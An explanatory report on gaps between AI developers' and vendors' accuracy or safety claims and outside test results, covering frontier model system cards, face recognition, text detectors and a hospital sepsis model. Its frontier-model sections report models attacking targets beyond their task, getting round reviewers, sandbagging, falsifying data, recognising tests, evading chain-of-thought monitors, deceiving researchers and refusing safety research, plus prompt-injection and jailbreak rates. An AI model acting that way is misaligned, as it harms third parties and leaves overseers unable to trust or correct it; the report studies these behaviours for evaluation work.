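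That conclusion depends on OpenAI's threshold and on how well the task represents the real danger. OpenAI set the threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes the choice as difficult. It also notes that the protein task is more constrained than an open-ended design problem. A low score is some evidence that Astra lacks the ability, but a different panel of experts could have chosen a different threshold.

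How well safeguards appear to work depends on how hard testers try to break them. The four testing organisations looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that it should refuse, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search, which used inside information about the safeguards and at least 200,000 hours of processor time, did find new ones, and the company then addressed them. The outside teams' failure to find a jailbreak was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

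The way a developer counts attacks matters too. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan used a separate set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

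1 − (1 − p)^15 = 8.5%

and p would be about 0.6%. Astra would then have resisted about 99.4% of single attempts, so the two results are closer than they look. For a company whose software agent reads thousands of web pages a day, the chance of at least one success is the more useful figure.

OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rests partly on a simulation. The company replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with both models and used a monitoring program to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But the monitor judged behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it works, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in those notes. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect less revealing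 notes rather than better behaviour.

### How completely developers document their tests

Outsiders can judge a safety claim only if the developer explains how it ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies' reports were probably less complete.

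STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

| Best result in any of the three reports | Number of criteria |
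|---|---|
| Fully met | 8 |
| Partly met | 8 |
| Not met | 7 |

The table combines the best parts of all three reports, so each report did worse than the table shows. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. None of the companies gave an example question or stated which results would have changed its conclusion. None fully described its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and training a tester uses to bring out what a model can do.

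An accurate report can still omit the comparison readers most need. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test.

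Reed and colleagues applied a standard they had helped write, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. The results should therefore be read as a measure of how far the reports fell short of that standard, not as evidence that the companies broke a rule. Reporting has improved in some ways since then. For example, OpenAI's Astra card gives the number of questions, the human comparison and the threshold for each of the four tests of High biological ability.

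Developers give less detail on social effects such as bias and energy use. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly outside studies and leaderboards. The study covered seven subjects:

- bias
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental cost
- privacy
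- financial cost
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a subject if it contained no evaluation of it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The researchers' choice of sources makes this gap look larger than it is. They included developers' release reports regardless of what they covered and gave them 0 for every subject they left out, whereas they chose outside papers that had studied one of the seven subjects and so were unlikely to score 0.

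The scores also measure how much a source reports, not whether its test was sound. They are more useful for comparing developers. Google averaged 1.30 in its release reports, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only about 8% of release reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Outside researchers can test a model for bias, but they depend on the developer for figures on labour and energy.

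### How a weak test makes a model look safer

One test in OpenAI's report on o3 was too easy. The company asked o3 and an earlier model, o1, to pick the one right answer to each question about problems in virology experiments. Both scored 59%, so the newer model looked no more capable. SecureBio, the nonprofit research group behind the test, later asked both models to pick every right answer, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the limit of what the easier format could measure. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method when OpenAI reported on o3, and OpenAI used the harder format for Astra.

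Refusals can also make a model look less capable. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it declined many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure to be cautious, because someone who got past the model's refusals might get the correct answers.

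A very low score may also reflect a fault in the test. In another biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Astra scored 0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random should give the right answer about a fifth of the time, so the zero is a poor measure of Astra's knowledge. OpenAI retired the test after finding that some versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a label in the test's files.

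Testers with small budgets will tend to underestimate the risk from a dangerous ability because they make too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries five times has only a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance. The best of many runs is therefore closer to what matters for a dangerous ability, although on a leaderboard it exaggerates what customers will get. OpenAI accepts that its tests can underestimate what a model can do, describing its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

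A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that its monitors would probably not reliably catch the model if it tried to do this covertly. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment does not show that it sandbags unprompted.

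Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

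A simple model shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose Astra behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate m when it does not. If it recognises a share r of tests, then

observed rate = (1 − r) × m

If Astra recognised 51% of the runs in this task as tests, an observed rate of 0.17% would mean a true rate of about 0.35%, still far below Sol's 36%. Astra would have to recognise 99.5% of the runs for the true rate to be 36%. The recognition Astra expressed in writing therefore cannot explain the improvement over Sol. Apollo's caution is still reasonable, because Astra may also have recognised tests without writing so, and nobody knows how often.

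### Whether Astra stays within its task

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that Astra was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's own tests support this. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
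| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the tests with the automated reviewer and the warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them. It designed the planted-target test after an incident in which earlier models took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test. The company says it did not build any training exercises to match that test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general.

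Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the same claim before release and got a less favourable result. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not harm a real system. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by creating fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

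OpenAI published these findings in the card on the day of release, but did not include a rate for Sol. More than three weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives a higher rate than the card's 12%. The two figures may cover different scenarios or count different actions, so the later one is not necessarily a correction.

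AISI's result contradicts OpenAI's claim as a general statement, but not OpenAI's measurements. Astra did better than Sol in the situations OpenAI chose and worse in the one AISI chose. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

The main objection to AISI's test is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems, and could make it look more dangerous than it is. AISI accepts that this would weaken the evidence and was running further experiments. It also notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real surroundings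 as simulated before going beyond their task.

AISI had seen such behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions against outside parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. One agent offered malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The counts do not show which model is more prone to this, because the models may have had different numbers of runs.

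### Biology, hacking and sabotage

Outside testers agreed more closely with OpenAI about what Astra can do.

| Subject | OpenAI's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct | SecureBio: 58%, leaving out refused questions |
| Declining dangerous biology requests | 99.8% safe on severe requests, 97.0% on those with both good and bad uses | SecureBio: refused 82.9% of requests that it should refuse |
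| Hacking | Critical, the first OpenAI model at this level | Irregular: solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for Sol |

SecureBio's virology score confirms OpenAI's. If OpenAI had left out refused questions, as SecureBio did, its score would have been about 60%. SecureBio also tested a version of the model that would not refuse requests, so it could measure the model's underlying ability better than a customer could.

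The results on dangerous requests differ more. SecureBio and OpenAI used different prompts and may have used different standards for which answers were dangerous, so OpenAI's figure was not necessarily wrong. Still, a reader should not expect Astra to decline 99.8% of the requests that an outside expert would call dangerous. SecureBio confirmed that Astra was more cautious than Sol, which had refused 66.2%. Astra was also somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests, allowing 95.3% of them compared with Sol's 99%.

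OpenAI's own hacking tests of Astra produced more alarming results than the outside test. OpenAI's experts let the model work without guidance on a well-protected browser and operating system, at a high effort setting and with up to 64 subagents. It produced working attacks on the browser in 41 hours and on the operating system in less than 12. Irregular, a security company, recorded successful attacks on real software but none on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's larger effort may have brought out more of the model's ability. A Critical rating also has some publicity value for OpenAI, which offers the same abilities to companies that defend computer networks.

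The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) later further supported OpenAI's rating. Both models solved the institute's hardest simulated company network, in which it had planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' ability, not what an ordinary customer could do with them.

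AISI has also published reassuring results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. The test found no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, which a developer checking only for sabotage could have missed. In a similar test of Astra, AISI found no sabotage and very few refusals.

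Limited access and time restricted what the testers could conclude. Apollo could not read Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's recognition of tests with GPT-5.5's. AISI ran out of time for a full study of whether people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. In AISI's long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

### Disclosures that hurt the discloser

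A developer has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look worse, so such results usually deserve more trust than favourable ones. OpenAI said in its launch summary that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. AISI's tests are consistent with this. Astra followed instructions about what to write in its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI also estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. When a model needs to write less reasoning, a monitor has less to read. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

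A developer can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less revealing. If training penalises the model for admitting to shortcuts, it may learn to stop mentioning them rather than stop taking them. In a hypothetical example, a model takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them. After the penalty, it still takes 30 but mentions only five. Someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

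Such pressure would weaken any safety result that depends on reading a model's reasoning, including OpenAI's flag counts for Astra. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, but it was still investigating why Astra had become so much better at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which suggests that the model could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

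OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed in late September that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. In those tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

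The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even of a model the company expected to be a major improvement. It is weaker evidence about the models that pass. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, knowing that AISI had seen it attack targets outside its task in 12% of simulated runs. An outsider would need results for both models on the same tests to judge how far apart they were.

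## Which gaps recur and why they persist

The table sets the main claim in each of the seven cases so far beside what others measured.

| Case | Claim | Outside result | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST rankings | IDEMIA: first in "most of the tested scenarios" | Several vendors lead different rankings at the same time | The vendor chooses which rankings to quote |
| IntelliVision | Zero gender or racial bias | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth | No test supported the claim |
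| UK police database | Home Office: right person returned in over 99% of searches | 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8, with false positives for 5.5% of searches for Black volunteers and 0.04% for White ones | Unstated threshold; an average over all groups |
| Workado | 98.3% accurate | 74.5% at best on non-academic text | Test data unlike the use |
| Legal research tools | LexisNexis: "100% hallucination-free" linked citations | Lexis+ AI gave false or unsupported answers to 17% of questions | A narrower measure than buyers would expect |
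| Frontier benchmarks | OpenAI: o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | About 10% | A different version, with more computing |
| Frontier safety reports | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra stays within its task better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of one set of simulated runs, and did so more often than Sol | Test situations unlike those the outside tester chose |

Nobody has shown that the claim in the IDEMIA Public Security row is false. The 74.5% in the Workado row comes from the developers of the model behind Workado's detector, not from an independent tester.

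### Seven causes

Most of the differences come from seven causes, and one case often has several of them.

1. The test data do not resemble the use. Workado quoted a result on research abstracts to people who were checking marketing copy. Face recognition has the same problem on a larger scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in controlled settings at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, but calls accuracy on surveillance images much lower and harder to measure.
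2. A more flattering measure replaces the one the buyer needs. LexisNexis promised that its links led to real documents, while a lawyer also needs the document to support the answer.
3. The vendor gives no threshold. The Home Office's "over 99%" was accurate only at settings that also produced many false positives.
4. The figure belongs to another version. Meta quoted a leaderboard score for a Llama 4 variant that developers could not download.
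5. The figure is the best of many. Meta had privately tested 27 variants on that leaderboard, and face recognition vendors can pick from dozens of NIST rankings.
6. An average hides groups. A low overall false match rate can coexist with a rate hundreds of times higher for older women from one region than for young men from another.
7. Nobody ran a relevant test. The FTC alleges that IntelliVision had no testing to support its claim of zero bias.

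When a company advertises a result without a relevant test, its claim is false or unsupported. Workado's claim also falls into this group, if the FTC's account is right.

With the other causes, the vendor's claim is usually true. Meta's experimental variant did score 1417, and o3 did pass 25% with enough computing power. An outsider who repeated the vendor's test exactly would probably get the same figure, and would discover the problem only by running a test closer to what customers do. Whether a claim is false can also depend on its wording. LexisNexis may have kept its narrow promise about hallucinations, while Thomson Reuters broke its broader one.

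Buyers can easily spot some of these causes by checking whether the claim gives a threshold, date and version number. But they can't tell from the claim whether the company published only the best of many scores.

### Epic's sepsis model

A list drawn from seven cases will fit those seven, so it needs testing on another. Epic Systems sells health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The software includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, several times an hour.

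Epic developed and checked the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

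In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They used 38,455 past hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at their own medical centre. About 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, and the researchers counted only the scores from before sepsis began. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33%. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case.

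The model also gave clinicians little new information. In 183 cases, or 7% of all the sepsis cases, it flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Some press coverage reads as if the figure were 7% of the cases clinicians had missed.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It said the low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have caught fewer cases than the 33% detected at Michigan's setting of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which summarises performance across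 all thresholds.

Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers could see the model's full formula and accuracy measurements. This addresses complaints from hospitals, which are Epic's customers, better than complaints from outsiders.

Epic's accuracy figures probably differed from Michigan's because the two had measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

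Timing alone can greatly change the result. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
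| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Epic's own range lies between the first two rows. In the last row, the model did no better than chance, since 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors' existing suspicions of infection. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because it has less information of every kind early in a stay. Doctors also order some of the tests counted as signs of treatment, such as blood cultures, for patients they do not yet believe have sepsis.

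Epic released a second version in 2022 that adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). That may be so, but Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model. Work on the new version began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the published criticism cannot have prompted it.

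This time Epic's figures held up. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Andrew Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes their confirmation more convincing. But Epic's figures were hardly public, since the researchers' source for them is an online meeting with two people from the company.

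Hospitals still had many false alarms despite a good AUROC. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out cases that began in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that point. At Michigan, these made up 30% of all cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the rest caught only about 42% of the total.

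Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. These figures include many easy cases, because 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the group with most of the sepsis cases.

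Several of the seven causes fit Epic's case. The company's measure was more flattering than the one hospitals needed, Epic itself raised the issue of which threshold was chosen, and averages hid differences between hospitals and patients. The software version matters too. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, so a hospital that reads the favourable results of 2026 could be running the software that did badly in 2021.

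But the list should include an eighth cause, which is testing a product on data that contains part of the answer. This happened with Epic's first model, which used doctors' orders as an input. The cause would also cover language models trained on a benchmark's solutions, which outsiders have suspected more often than they have proved.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to software.

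Suppose that half the AI-text detectors on sale are good and half are poor. A good one is worth $100 a year to a teacher and costs $80 to supply, while a poor one is worth $40 and costs $20. Teachers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. The makers of good detectors cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market. Teachers then realise that only poor detectors remain, and the price falls to $40 or less. Good detectors go unsold, even though a sale at $90 would benefit both the teacher and the maker.

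When the maker of a poor detector can claim 99% accuracy as easily as the maker of a good one, advertising does not help customers tell the two apart. This seems to be partly true of the detector market, where customers cannot use the advertised figure to choose between websites that all claim 99%.

The rest of Akerlof's prediction fits less well. Good detectors have stayed on the market, and face recognition has improved enormously. One reason may be that software costs little to copy, so a good vendor can survive at a low price once it has paid for development. Another is that buyers have some information about accuracy, since NIST publishes results for face recognition and universities can try detectors on old essays. None of the seven cases includes data on what customers would have paid if they had known the true accuracy, so there is only indirect evidence that good products leave the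 market when buyers can't judge quality.

### Who pays for a test

An independent test would solve Akerlof's problem, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, but whoever pays for the test gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a proper test of a sepsis model costs $200,000 and would save each of 100 hospitals $20,000. The hospitals would save $2 million in total, but no single hospital has a reason to pay for the test, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish.

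The long delays before anyone tested Epic's models are consistent with this. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had installed it before the Michigan study appeared in 2021. The second version had been on sale for more than three years when Wong and colleagues published what they describe as the first large multicentre study of it. They also note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients.

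GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that researchers had studied how biometric systems perform in real settings much less than in laboratories. NIST tests at public expense, which avoids the problem of who pays, but its main test is the cheaper kind, which uses stored images.

These delays show that tests are rare, but they don't show that cost is the reason. A hospital already has the patient records it needs for a test, and some text detectors can be checked with a few hundred old essays. The benefit of a test is also less widely shared than the example implies. The score at which the second sepsis model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so each hospital would still have to do some testing of its own. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get too many alerts.

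### What contracts say about accuracy

A vendor can advertise an accuracy figure and decline to guarantee it in the contract. FaceFirst, which sold police a system built on Cognitec's algorithm, claimed on its website an identification rate above 95% in US government tests. In its 2015 contract with a regional agency in San Diego, the company made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product's face recognition. The Perpetual Line-Up, a report on American police use of the technology, found both statements and traced the 95% figure to a 2006 test.

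The disclaimer made it harder for the agency to recover its money if the software performed badly. It would not necessarily protect FaceFirst from a regulator, because the FTC's substantiation rule applies to what a company advertises. One contract cannot show how common such terms are in AI sales, although sellers of ordinary software often disclaim warranties.

Some contracts even forbid customers to publish test results. Database engineers call this a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist David DeWitt. *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020), a post on the database blog Small Datum, describes an unusual countermeasure in the terms of Amazon's cloud business, which let Amazon test other companies' products and publish the results even if those companies' own terms forbid it.

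Some AI vendors have similar clauses. Luma AI's terms prohibit publishing "benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service. The site's *Benchmarking Non-Disclosure Restriction* describes an NVIDIA clause that, with an exception, requires customers to get written permission before sharing test results outside their company.

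Henderson and Lemley (2025), two legal scholars, argue that there are compelling reasons to treat many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use as unenforceable, partly because they discourage good-faith research. They concede that this would leave developers with fewer tools against harmful misuse, and would prefer that legislators decide which restrictions should stand. Even a void clause can deter testing, because few university researchers want to go to court to find out whether it is valid.

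Nobody knows how many tests such clauses have prevented, and unpublished tests leave little trace. LexisNexis's ban on automated access slowed the Stanford researchers but did not stop them. vLex withheld its results from Vals AI's study, as Vals AI's own rules allowed.

### Buyers with other priorities

Some buyers do not want the most accurate product or setting. Wilding and Boffey reported that British police forces lobbied to get their lower threshold back, despite the known bias, because the higher one gave them fewer leads. Better information for the buyer would not have closed that gap, because false matches harmed the people in the database, who had no say in the purchase.

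Hospitals have their own reasons to install a sepsis model. US health agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the medical news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Such payments give hospitals a reason to install the model before checking it, though the report does not show that any hospital knowingly accepted a bad one.

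A hospital may also care more about survival than about AUROC. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its early warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. That result is compatible with the poor figures from Michigan, because even an inaccurate alert can make staff look at a patient sooner.

The evidence on buyers' motives is strongest for the police, because journalists obtained internal documents. For the other products, the motives are mostly inferred from incentives.

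### Late penalties

The FTC acted against IntelliVision about six years after the company's claims first appeared. It acted against Workado after about 18 months, counting from the October 2023 website claims that Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* cites. IntelliVision paid no fine and kept whatever it had earned from its claims.

Under such rules, an exaggerated claim can be profitable. IntelliVision, for example, faces a fine only if it breaks the FTC's order in future. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exaggerated claim brings a small vendor $500,000 in extra sales, and that it has a one in 20 chance of leading to an FTC case that would cost the vendor $1 million in legal fees and lost business. The expected cost is $50,000, a tenth of the gain. A fine for the first offence would have to be about $9 million to remove the expected profit.

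Two settlements are too few to establish a typical delay, and both involved small companies. Larger vendors may fear bad publicity more than the FTC. They also have more to lose from a customer who tests the product before renewing a contract.

### How common the gaps are

None of the evidence so far shows what share of vendors' claims are wrong. Regulators, journalists and researchers tend to look at claims they already doubt, and failed claims are more newsworthy than accurate ones.

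Published tests can make exaggerated accuracy claims look much more common than they are if outsiders are more likely to test and publicise those claims. If 100 of 1,000 claims are seriously exaggerated, and outsiders test and publicise one in five of these but only one in 50 of the others, the public will hear about 20 failures and 18 successes. More than half of the known cases will be failures, although 90% of all the claims were sound.

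Published tests can also make the market look better than it is, if companies with weak products refuse testing more often. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Turnitin have each declined an outside test. The list of causes is similarly biased towards those that outsiders can detect. Customers can discover a mismatch between versions by trying the product, but outsiders may never find out that a company trained on the test questions.

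Studies that compare many products or scores are a better guide. The surveillance research group IPVM tested cameras and software from eight makers. Its engineer Mert Karakaya told Biometric Update (*IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions*) that accuracy often fell short of claims of 99% or more, and he blamed idealised test conditions. This does not give a rate, and the eight makers were well-known brands rather than a random sample.

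For frontier models, SPAR found that developers' benchmark scores were on average 5 points higher than outside results, but usually close to them. Reuel and colleagues found notable disagreement in about half of the groups they could compare. Both studies cover only scores that someone else had also measured, a small minority of those published. Neither result can be generalized to text detectors or hospital software, where outsiders find it harder to repeat a vendor's test.

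To estimate how common gaps are in one of these markets, a tester would have to list every product on sale, draw claims at random and test each one under the conditions its customers face. A sample of 100 claims would be enough for a useful estimate. If 30 failed, the tester could be 95% confident that between about 22% and 40% of all claims in the market would fail, provided that no vendor could refuse testing.

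## How much weight a developer's safety report can bear

The gaps between advertised and measured accuracy suggest an argument about frontier developers' safety reports.

1. Sellers' figures are often better than the figures outsiders get for the same product.
2. Much of the difference arises because sellers profit from good results and choose their own tests.
3. Frontier developers also profit from good results and choose most of the safety tests they report.
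4. Outsiders should therefore check a safety report before anyone relies on it.

The seven cases make the first premise look more secure than it is. Nobody has measured how often vendors exaggerate, and on one science benchmark Epoch AI's scores nearly matched the developers' own. But the argument holds even if exaggeration is uncommon. If one safety report in 20 were badly wrong about a model's ability to help make weapons, checking the reports would still be very valuable.

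The second premise explains only some of the gaps. Meta's choice among many private variants fits it, but nobody could identify the settings behind the gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The freedom to choose the test matters even when nobody means to mislead, because a company may honestly choose the settings in which its model works best and still publish a figure that customers can't reproduce.

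### How safety reports differ from advertisements

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, because frontier developers differ from IntelliVision and Workado in ways that could make their reports more reliable.

Unlike an advertisement, a system card is a technical document. IntelliVision published no data to support its claim of "zero gender or racial bias", while OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra was detailed enough that critics could use it to dispute the company's launch claims. However, companies draw advertising claims from their cards, and far more people see those claims than read the cards.

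A false safety report can also have legal consequences. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered by the act.

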